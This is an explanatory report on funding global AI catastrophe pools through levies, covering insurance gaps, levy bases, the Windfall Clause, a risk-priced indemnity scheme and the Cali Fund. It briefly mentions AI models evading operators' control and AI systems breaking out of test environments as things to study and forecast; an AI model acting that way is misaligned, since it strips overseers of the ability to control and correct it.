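# Levies on technology revenue to fund global catastrophic-risk pools: design, administration and governance

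## What is a levy-funded catastrophe pool, and why propose one?

A levy-funded catastrophe pool is a fund that a defined group of companies pays into to help prevent or respond to a worldwide disaster. The levy is the charge they pay for that stated purpose, and it may be compulsory or agreed among them. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm people across the world. Examples include a severe pandemic and a large failure of artificial intelligence (AI), such as AI systems disabling power grids in many countries at once. Human extinction is the extreme case, but many of the events the term covers would leave survivors who need help.

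Recent proposals mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies describe the danger themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or give them a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Their revenue is also growing fast. Anthropic's was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

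No global pool of this kind appears to exist for AI. The closest equivalents are in other fields, such as the nuclear industry's liability pools and the Cali Fund, a United Nations biodiversity fund that takes contributions from companies using genetic data.

### What the money can buy

A pool can pay for four kinds of work. Research to prevent disasters, such as how to detect an AI model that evades its operators' control, needs steady grants over many years, and it is hard to tell afterwards which disasters it averted. Preparedness requires stockpiles, trained response teams and rehearsed plans, all of which need upkeep because supplies expire and staff leave. Emergency relief needs cash within days after a disaster. Compensating victims can take years, because someone must first decide who counts as a victim and what each loss was worth.

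Founders can promise all of this from one pool, but money spent on research is no longer available to compensate victims. A fund that exists mainly to compensate will tend to build up reserves, while one that has spent heavily on prevention may have little left when a disaster happens. The founders therefore have to agree on the fund's purpose before they can decide how much money it needs.

### One dollar, from sale to recipient

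Suppose the levy is one percent of revenue. A developer, the payer, sells $100 of access to its model and owes one dollar. The collector, perhaps a national tax office or an international agency, checks the developer's accounts and collects the dollar. An earmarking rule, which legally restricts money from a charge to its stated purpose, prevents a finance ministry from spending the dollar on roads.

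The collector passes the dollar to a trustee, often a bank, which legally holds the money, invests it and pays it out on instruction. Meanwhile, the secretariat, the fund's permanent staff, has invited and checked applications, and it recommends a plan to train hospitals to work through a long computer outage. If the governing board approves the plan, it instructs the trustee to send the dollar to an implementing body, here a health ministry, which runs the training and reports back. For relief and compensation, the trustee also has to wait until an agreed condition, the trigger, has occurred before releasing the money.

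The chain includes many roles so that each can check another. The board decides who gets the money but cannot withdraw it from the bank that holds it, and the bank has no say in the decision. One organisation can fill several of these roles to save overhead, but each combination removes a check. The sums would justify some care, since a one percent levy on Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would have raised $163 million.

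### Why charge the developers?

When a developer sells access to a model, people who took no part in the sale can suffer if the model helps someone to build a weapon. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a company that does not bear it has too little reason to reduce it. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, argued that the public "bears the catastrophic risk without ever having been asked". A levy makes those who profit pay part of the cost.

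This is a weaker argument for a charge on revenue in particular than it first seems. A levy set at a flat share of revenue charges careful and careless developers the same amount per sale, so it raises money without rewarding caution. To change what developers do, the charge would have to be a risk-priced fee, which rises with the estimated danger of the payer's activity.

Another argument is that a company has too little financial reason to prevent damage greater than it could pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If a developer with assets of $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion). But a court cannot collect more than the company has, so the company's own expected loss is only $100 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing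 the danger.

A proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages above what the responsible firm can pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried the same proposal and named two expected benefits. Victims would have more money to claim against, and rivals would have a reason to watch one another because each would help pay for the others' accidents.

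Joint liability of that kind collects money only after a disaster. A levy can collect it beforehand, which matters if the disaster also ruins the companies that have to pay. Anthropic has a reported valuation near $2 trillion, but little of that would be available to victims as cash after a catastrophe the company had caused. Investors would be unlikely to still value it so highly, and Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it under terms it cannot cancel.

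### What private insurers will cover

Companies normally buy insurance against losses they could not cover themselves. Evidence from 2026 indicates that developers cannot buy enough, at least for the largest losses. If they could, the case for a separate pool would be much weaker.

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in the National Law Review). It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. These statements warrant some caution, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to make it harder for investors to sue, and the words "may" and "potentially" are tentative.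 But they are consistent with Anthropic's experience of a smaller loss. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has also given indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit.

The limits of the policies now on sale are firmer evidence. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy against errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story by Jean Eaglesham. Insurers who specialise in AI told the Journal that the biggest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens of billions of dollars, possibly hundreds of billions. The Munich Re policy would cover at most 0.5% of a $10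 billion loss, the bottom of that range. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business benefits if people believe there is a large unmet need. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, also sees too little capacity, though he says this is changing.

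A broader survey of the market comes from RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the policy wordings that insurers file with state regulators. As Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, recounts, they sorted insurers by what their policies do about AI:

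- Some exclude it. Verisk, whose standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, though RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted them.
- Some cover it expressly, among them Munich Re, AXA XL and a few specialist start-ups.
- The largest group does neither. RAND's judgement is that this silence keeps cover possible and makes disputes more likely.

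The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risks that insurance covers are covered silently, Hindustan Times reports. But exclusions are spreading. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, which doesn't name the review behind the number.

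RAND mainly studied ordinary businesses that use AI, so the way it sorts policies is only indirect evidence about catastrophes at frontier developers. Its work on accumulation is more relevant. Insurance works when most policyholders make no claims in a given year and their premiums cover the few who do. In accumulation, one cause produces many claims at once. RAND describes five ways AI could cause this, including an attack that works on many AI systems at once and a fault in a widely used model that affects every customer who depends on it.

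Past losses give insurers little help in pricing such an event. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or improper training, and 599 of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, also finds that generative AI strains the standard tests of insurability, in part because the maximum possible loss is excessive.

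Abraham and Sharkey (2026), however, predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many policies already cover it without mentioning it, and cyber insurance, which also began with tiny amounts of express cover, is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This is persuasive for everyday losses, but less so for extreme ones. A study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, as summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, finds that operational errors with clear causes and limited losses look manageable, while failures that strike many organisations together, and extreme scenarios with little history, are much harder to insure. A catastrophe pool would address these harder cases.

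A gap in insurance does not by itself justify a levy. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) agrees that traditional insurance fails here but recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) favours a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants government measures to help the private market grow, and some in the industry have called for a federal backstop, a promise by the government to cover losses above a certain level. A levy can more readily than a liability policy pay for relief when no court has found anyone at fault, and for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

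### Harm that no payment can repair

The most serious objection to a catastrophe pool is that money cannot make good an extinction-level event, because nobody would be left to pay or be compensated. A Common Dreams article argues that all such tools, from liability insurance to compensation funds, assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that this assumption fails when the harm is catastrophic or existential. The article proposes regulating in advance, through licences, independent tests before release and legal power to halt dangerous work. A Bloomberg Law article for companies that buy insurance similarly concedes that insurance "may largely become irrelevant" when harm is on a civilizational scale.

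The objection is correct for extinction, and it applies to deterrence as well as compensation. The threat of having to pay later cannot deter a company from taking a risk that could leave no courts to enforce payment.

Defenders of a pool can reply that a levy collects money before a catastrophe, while it can still be put to use. On that view, the pool addresses extinction risk by funding research and preparedness, and this spending should be judged by how much it reduces the danger. That is hard to measure, because a prevented catastrophe leaves no event to count. Defenders who make this reply also concede a point to the critics, since a fund can pay for a safety test but cannot forbid the release of a model that fails it. A levy could therefore support licensing but not replace it. The *Common Dreams* article proposes both, with a licence that would require insurance and compensation funds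 "scaled to plausible harms".

Relief and compensation are still valuable after disasters that leave survivors. A pandemic that killed ten million people would leave far more people bereaved, sick or impoverished, and a pool that got help to them quickly would do a great deal of good.

### How a levy differs from taxes, insurance and gifts

Governments could pay for all of this from general taxation, which has a far wider base, and a treasury can borrow in an emergency. But legislators weigh catastrophe research against schools and pensions each year, and taxpayers who gain little from the technology share the cost. A levy charges the industry instead and reserves the money for this purpose. However, earmarked money stays committed to the use set in law even when needs change, and income from an AI levy might collapse just after an AI disaster, when customers had stopped buying and the pool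 most needed refilling.

With ordinary insurance, a company pays a premium and the insurer covers that company's losses up to a limit. A company that pays a levy gets no such cover unless the rules provide it, and the people who benefit may be strangers on another continent. Insurers also often simulate how a model errs before they will cover it, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit, and a flat levy includes no such check. If paying into the pool also reduced what a company owes in court, the levy could create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

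In philanthropy, the donor decides how much to give, to what cause and when. Hindustan Times reports, for instance, that Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on studying AI's effects on the economy and society. That is more than the $163 million in the one-percent example, but Anthropic chose both the sum and the subject, and its competitors don't have to match it. Some proposals, such as the Windfall Clause, fall between a gift and a levy. Under the clause, a developer would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would then be binding.

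## What should be charged, and at what rate?

A levy could apply only to extraordinary profit, as the Windfall Clause would, or to every sale, as a one percent charge on revenue would, but many other bases are possible. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on revenue, windfall profits, electricity, chips and the units of text that AI models process, without recommending one over the rest. Most of these taxes would fund general budgets or support workers who lose their jobs, but a levy for a catastrophe pool would face the same practical problems: someone has to measure the base, payers will try to avoid the charge, others may end up bearing it, and the income may be unsteady.

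### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest base to measure, because companies already record what they charge customers and auditors check the figures. A revenue levy could also collect from companies that do not yet make a profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for example, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali.

Deciding which revenue counts is hard. Anthropic sells little besides AI, but Google builds its models into a search engine and office software, and customers don't pay a separate price for the AI part. Such a company could assign most of a bundle's price to the products outside the levy. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) explains that Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year split off their AI businesses as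 stand-alone entities. They would then owe a 50 percent tax in shares. The bill defines an AI business so broadly that the definition would also cover Tesla and Dell. A catastrophe pool could instead charge sales of access to models above a stated level of capability, though some disputes over bundles would remain.

Charging only the revenue above the threshold avoids a sudden jump in what a company owes. If a company with $200 million in revenue owed one percent of all of it and a company with $199 million owed nothing, the last million dollars of sales would add $2 million to the larger company's bill.

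If a levy depends on where a developer's customers are, the developer cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has proposed a revenue levy on every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. The money would go to a central European fund for culture, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, which gives no rate. Such a levy can provoke the payers' home government. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened tariffs against those that refused to withdraw them, according to *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026).

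Who bears a revenue levy depends on competition. A developer selling below cost to win customers may absorb the charge, while one with few rivals can pass it on by raising prices. The levy's income would follow sales, so it would usually be steadier than income from a levy on profit, though sales could still collapse after an AI disaster.

### Profit

A levy on profit spares companies that are losing money, so it would currently collect nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A developer can stay unprofitable for years because it spends everything it earns on training more capable models, and those models are the reason for wanting a pool.

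Profit is also easier than revenue to reduce on paper. A developer can move profit to a low-tax country by transferring its intellectual property to an affiliate there and paying that affiliate a large licence fee. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites academic estimates that companies shift around 40 percent of global corporate profits offshore, which costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year. Deductions reduce the base further. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 1.4 percent for Amazon and 2.4 percent for Microsoft, against a standard rate of 21 percent. A levy on the profit that companies report to shareholders could avoid part of this problem, because faster tax write-offs for equipment do not reduce that profit.

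Governments have tried to work together to fix profit shifting. Under a plan from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the countries where a large multinational has its customers could tax a quarter of its profit above a 10 percent margin. A developer with a profit of $30 billion on revenue of $100 billion would have $20 billion above the margin, so those countries could tax $5 billion. If a tenth of its sales were in France, France could tax $500 million of that. More than 140 countries committed to the wider reform, but Windfall Trust reports that American objections have stalled this part of it, and that a 15 percent minimum tax will go ahead without applying to American multinationals. A global pool that relied on the same cooperation would probably stall too, since most frontier developers are American.

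Shareholders bear most of a profit levy, although workers and customers can bear some of it. The income from a profit levy is unsteady. If a company has $100 billion in sales and $90 billion in fixed costs, a ten percent fall in sales removes its whole profit, so a profit levy would raise nothing, while a revenue levy would raise only a tenth less.

Rates on revenue and rates on profit are not directly comparable. A levy of 1 percent of revenue takes 10 percent of the profit of a company with a 10 percent margin, but 2 percent of the profit of a company with a 50 percent margin. The Cali Fund's suggested rates, 0.1 percent of revenue or 1 percent of profit, come to the same sum for a company with a 10 percent margin.

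### Tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or produces. Developers usually charge business customers by the token, so a token tax can be added to the invoice. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a bill in the US Congress would introduce such a tax to pay for housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly.

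The tax can be a percentage of the price or a fixed sum per token. Irwin and colleagues favour a percentage, which they illustrate with a rate of 10 percent. This is in effect a revenue levy on one product. The investor Mark Cuban prefers a fixed charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens and estimates that it could raise up to $10 billion a year, according to *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure*, on the news aggregator Head Topics. At 50 cents, raising $10 billion would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

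A fixed charge per token becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5 percent to a price of $10, but 50 percent to a price of $1. The burden would be greatest on the cheapest models, which are usually the least capable and so the least likely to cause a catastrophe.

Different models also divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count varies by language, so a uniform charge per token would cost speakers of some languages more. Only the developer sees the whole process that produces an answer. Irwin and colleagues describe how a dishonest developer could report a smaller count by dividing the text differently, use a cheaper model than the one it bills for, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model generates while reasoning.

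They propose that the cloud company running the model should check the developer's reports, in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the developer pays according to the average token use for that type of model.
3. If that fails too, auditors inspect how the model generates its answers.

Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now collectors would have to use the third, intrusive stage. A company that runs an openly available model on its own chips would not need a cloud company, and finding such a company might require an international register of advanced chips.

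They would also tax only final consumption, exempting AI that businesses buy as an input to other products. That makes sense for a consumption tax, which they expect companies to pass on at least partly to consumers. The exemption makes less sense for a catastrophe pool, because a model that a bank uses can fail as badly as one that a household uses. Income would grow with use, but under a percentage tax, falling prices could cancel out that growth.

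### Computing and electricity

Some proposals in Congress would tax the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Electricity meters make this base easy to measure, and data centres run day and night, so the income should be steady. But electricity use doesn't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or streaming films. Operators could avoid the charge by building abroad, and those that stayed would pass much of it on to the companies that rent their machines.

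A levy on computing is better targeted. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on a chip. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training a model or running one. Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax, but they prefer to tax tokens. Their reason is that a developer that halves the computing needed to produce 1,000 tokens would also halve its FLOP tax on them, even though the AI replaces just as much human work.

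That objection is about jobs, but a model's capability matters more to a catastrophe pool. The European Union's AI Act already uses the amount of computing used in training as a rough proxy for capability and risk. A levy on training would raise money irregularly, since each developer trains only a few large models. A developer could also avoid a national levy by training a model abroad and selling it at home. The developer's investors or customers would bear the cost, as they would with a levy on revenue.

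### Very large profits: the Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which an AI company promises to donate part of its profit if that profit becomes historically unprecedented. It defines a windfall as an annual profit of about one percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would sign the contract with the body that will distribute the money. The proposal is mainly meant to share the gains from AI and support people it puts out of work, but such a contract could name a catastrophe pool as the recipient.

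They offer a set of brackets as an illustration and not as a firm proposal. The brackets work like those of an income tax, in that each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. World output in 2026 will be about $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the International Monetary Fund's regular forecast, which gives these thresholds:

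| Annual profit as a share of world product | The same in 2026 dollars | Rate within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126.3 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126.3 billion to $1.263 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.263 trillion to $12.63 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.63 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $500 billion would owe nothing on the first $126.3 billion and one percent of the remaining $373.7 billion. That is $3.7 billion, or 0.75 percent of its profit.

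A firm with a profit of $2 trillion would owe one percent of the $1.137 trillion in the second bracket ($11.4 billion) and 20 percent of the $737 billion above that ($147.4 billion). The total is $158.8 billion, or 7.9 percent of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues found only one existing company, Saudi Aramco, with profits above the threshold of 0.1 percent of gross world product. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 percent. Anthropic would owe nothing until its annual profit reached nearly eight times its revenue for the first half of 2026.

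Tying the thresholds to world product keeps them meaningful if AI makes the whole economy much larger. The contract would have to specify how to measure world product, because using the IMF's figure adjusted for price differences between countries, $222.8 trillion, would raise every threshold by about three quarters. The charge is based on the combined pre-tax profit of the company and its subsidiaries. The one percent bracket is meant to collect small sums early. A company that has already paid would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound, and the recipients would gain practice at distributing money.

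Company directors have a duty to shareholders, which may limit their power to promise such sums. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when it is signed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $158.8 billion has an expected cost of about $159 million, and less after discounting for the years before payment. In return, the company might recruit researchers more easily and face less pressure for heavy taxes or expropriation.

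### Would a clause make a race safer?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether competing companies would join a windfall clause and how joining would affect safety. It builds on an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which several developers race to build a transformative AI. Each developer has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0, which makes disaster certain if it wins, and 1, which makes disaster impossible. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every developer gets nothing.

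How much companies hate losing to each other matters a great deal. The model calls this enmity. At an enmity of 0, a company is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader chooses

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1,

where the lead is the gap in capability between the top two companies. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

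Under a clause, the winner gives away a fixed share of the prize. Losing becomes less painful, because the winner keeps less and the losers see some value in the donation. If *t* is the share pledged and *d* measures how bad the companies think the donation is, compared with a disaster, the clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t* × *d*).

Suppose *d* is 0.4 and the companies pledge half the prize. Enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, the leader's safety rises to 0.64, and the chance of disaster falls to 36 percent. A pledge of about 71 percent would remove the danger completely and raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71, on a scale where winning safely and keeping everything is worth 1.

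Bova and colleagues found this pattern across much of the model. In their standard case, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead both benefit from pledging the whole prize if *d* is at most about 0.4. They have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, for instance because of more competitors or higher enmity. Once they learn their positions, they usually still prefer to have the clause, which makes an early promise more credible. The main exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be safe anyway, because it gives up part of the prize and gets nothing in return.

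These results depend on assumptions that favour the clause. In the model, it takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody can gain by staying out. The winner pays what it owes, and companies know that they can make disaster impossible by slowing down enough. The model shows that a clause could reduce the pressure to race, but it is not evidence that real companies would sign.

The illustrative brackets, which companies would find cheap to sign, are also much too low to produce the safety gains in the model. A company with a $2 trillion profit would pledge only 7.9 percent of it. In the numerical example above, that share reduces the chance of disaster from 60 percent to about 58 percent.

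### Incentives and enforcement

Higher brackets would strengthen other objections, such as that the donation discourages investment. If an investment returns 20 percent before tax and the corporate tax rate is 25 percent, shareholders keep 15 percent. If the company is also in the 20 percent bracket and cannot deduct the donation, they keep 11 percent, and some useful projects will no longer be worth the risk. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are so unlikely that they hardly influence what a company does today. This is a fair reply for a company far from the threshold, but the disincentive grows as a windfall becomes more likely.

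Investors might also prefer companies that have not signed, which would put the more public-spirited developers at a disadvantage. In response, the paper suggests letting companies contribute shares instead of cash, and acknowledges that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

A company could not escape payment by moving profit to a subsidiary, because the clause applies to the whole group's profit. Paying everything out as dividends first would break the law, because the company must allow for its debts. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that selling the valuable AI to a company that has not signed should not help either, since the proceeds count as profit. Their argument is less convincing for an early sale. If a company with no other profit sells a model for a gain of $100 billion, before anyone knows that it will earn trillions, the gain is below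 the first threshold and the buyer, which has not signed, owes nothing.

The clause is meant for a company that earns several percent of world product, but it would be hardest to enforce against such a company, which might have enough power to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues also mention this concern. The pool would also have only a promise of money until a windfall arrived, and a catastrophe before then might well prevent the windfall from ever happening.

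### Two companies with equal revenue

Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, show how much the choice of base matters. Both have revenue of $40 billion a year, but Alder loses $10 billion because it spends heavily on training new models, while Birch makes a profit of $10 billion. The rates in the table are set so that the revenue levy and the profit levy each raise $800 million in total.

| | Alder | Birch |
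|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Profit or loss | $10 billion loss | $10 billion profit |
| Levy of 1% of revenue | $400 million | $400 million |
| Levy of 8% of profit | Nothing | $800 million |
| Windfall brackets | Nothing | Nothing |

The revenue levy makes Alder's loss four percent larger, which its investors would dislike but could probably fund. Under the profit levy, Birch pays the full amount, even though Alder may be building the more dangerous system. Neither company earns nearly enough to pay under the Windfall brackets. Revenue, with a threshold to protect small companies, is the most practical of these bases for a pool that needs money in the next few years.

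But because the revenue levy is flat, Alder could double its safety staff or dismiss them all and still owe $400 million. The levy might raise prices and so reduce sales a little, but it would discourage safe uses as much as dangerous ones. The profit levy is only slightly better. It falls by eight cents for each dollar Birch spends on safety, but it falls by the same amount for each dollar Birch spends on advertising.

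### A fee that rises with the danger

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points to the same weakness in the fees that American nuclear operators paid for a government indemnity against accidents. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant. Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, proposes an indemnity programme for AI whose fees would depend on estimated risk. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to join. The fee would work as follows:

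1. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
2. At regular intervals, perhaps every year, it surveys experts about how likely each disaster is. The developers must take part, but the great majority of respondents are independent experts with no financial interest in the answer. Insurers and other government agencies can also take part if they have no conflict of interest.
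3. The agency pays respondents according to a scoring rule that rewards honest answers.
4. It combines the estimates of likelihood and harm into a scale of fees and fixes that scale until the next survey.
5. A developer pays the fee each time it trains a large model. The fee depends on effective compute, which is the number of computing operations adjusted for how efficiently the developer's methods use them.

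Trout does not give an exact formula for the fee. The simplest would be the probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost. If the survey estimate were a one in 10,000 chance that a training run leads to a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. If better safeguards halved that estimate, the developer would save $50 million, so it would have a reason to install them if they cost less than that.

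The scoring rule is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It is designed for questions whose true answer nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores highly if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of a certain disaster is above or below one percent. On average they predict that 25 percent of the group will say "above", but 40 percent do. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. Those who said "above" score log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47. Those who said "below" score log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.22. (The full rule uses a particular kind of average and also rewards accurate predictions.)

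Experts have an incentive to answer honestly because their own beliefs are evidence of what others believe. An expert who has seen worrying test results has reason to think that other well-informed people are worried too, and that people who haven't seen such results will underestimate how common the worry is. Worry is then likely to be more common than the group predicts, so the expert does best by reporting it. This holds only if the expert expects enough of the others to be honest and has no outside reason to lie.

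### Could the estimates be reliable?

Developers have a reason to lie, since low risk estimates mean low fees. Trout suggests either paying so much for honest answers that lying isn't worth it, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The second option would be cheaper, but a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees can gain by exaggerating how dangerous those rivals are. Having many independent respondents would dilute both kinds of bias. However, the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company building it, so the agency will lose inside knowledge as it protects the survey from conflicts of interest.

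Respondents could also agree on their answers in advance. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward people who report it, and forbid participants from polling experts just before the official survey, because the rule works only if their predictions rest on what they privately know.

The rule can reveal what experts believe, but their estimates may still be wrong because they may all rely on the same mistaken evidence. Experience would not correct them quickly. If the true chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 each year, the chance of a decade without one is 99 percent. If it is one in 100, the chance is still 90 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore hardly help the agency choose between the two estimates, although one implies a fee ten times higher than the other.

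Trout says that the available studies of the mechanism agree with the theory and that more tests are needed. The study he cites on the Bayesian Truth Serum appeared in a marketing journal. Even if the method got people to answer honestly in that study, this would not show that experts can estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe.

The wording of the survey could also undermine developers' incentive to take care. In Trout's sample question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing. If they answered only that question, two developers who used the same amount of computing would pay the same fee, even if their safeguards were very different. To reward care, the agency would have to ask about each developer's practices, and the experts would need enough access to judge them.

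The estimates are probably more useful for ranking developers than for setting an exact price. An agency could place developers in a few broad fee bands according to safeguards that inspectors can verify, and use the survey to help decide which safeguards matter most. It could also ask the same experts to forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as AI systems breaking out of test environments, and give more weight to those whose forecasts prove accurate. Skill at forecasting small failures may not carry over to very large ones, but a track record would give the agency some evidence about whom to trust.

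## Do companies and states agree to pay when they can refuse?

Whatever its base and rate, a levy raises nothing if companies decline to pay it or governments never adopt it. Two recent attempts to charge an industry worldwide ran into these problems. The Cali Fund lets each company decide whether to pay. The Net-Zero Framework for shipping would make payment compulsory, but governments have twice put off adopting it.

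### Who should pay into the Cali Fund

A company developing a medicine can search online databases for useful genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes. Diplomats call such data digital sequence information. The Nagoya Protocol, in effect since 2014, requires a company to get permission to collect a physical sample and to agree on how to share the benefits. Those rules don't clearly cover a sequence already uploaded, as Asianet Newsable (2026) explains, so the country of origin may get nothing.

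Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, created the Cali Fund in November 2024 to close this gap. It charges whole industries, which avoids having to trace each sequence to each user. Their decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), applies to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over the preceding three years:

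- total assets of $20 million
- sales of $50 million
- profit of $5 million

A company in one of the covered industries should pay 1 percent of its profit or 0.1 percent of its revenue, but only if it uses genetic data directly or indirectly. The industries include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant breeding, biotechnology, and information services related to genetic data, including AI.

None of this is binding. Companies "should" pay at an "indicative rate", and governments have no duty to make them. A company that pays for a year gets a certificate that it has shared its benefits fairly, and is then not expected to pay more under the scheme for that year. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

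### What the fund could raise

*From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026), from the London School of Economics, gives the best estimate of the fund's potential. It applied the thresholds to company accounts and found 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries. The count excludes American companies because the United States is not a member of the convention.

The decision doesn't say whether a company should pay on profit or on revenue, so she assumes that each picks whichever is cheaper. A company with revenue of $100 million and profit of $6 million would pay $60,000 on profit, not $100,000 on revenue. A company that makes a loss would pay nothing. If every eligible company paid, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year, about half of what it would receive if they all had to pay on revenue, or all on profit.

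To estimate a more realistic figure, Makowska-Curran gives each company a probability of paying, which is the product of three numbers (capped at 1):

1. How readily companies in its industry join voluntary schemes. This is 0.50 for pharmaceuticals and 0.15 for information and AI.
2. Whether it has shares on a stock exchange, since investors and journalists watch listed companies more closely. This is 1.30 for listed companies and 0.85 for others.
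3. How much the industry relies on genetic data. This is 0.90 for pharmaceuticals and 0.75 for information and AI.

At these central values, a listed drug company has a 58.5 percent chance of paying (0.50 × 1.30 × 0.90), compared with just under 10 percent for an unlisted AI company. She varied the values in 10,000 simulations, and the fund received an average of $929 million a year. In nine in ten simulations, it received between $591 million and $1.3 billion a year.

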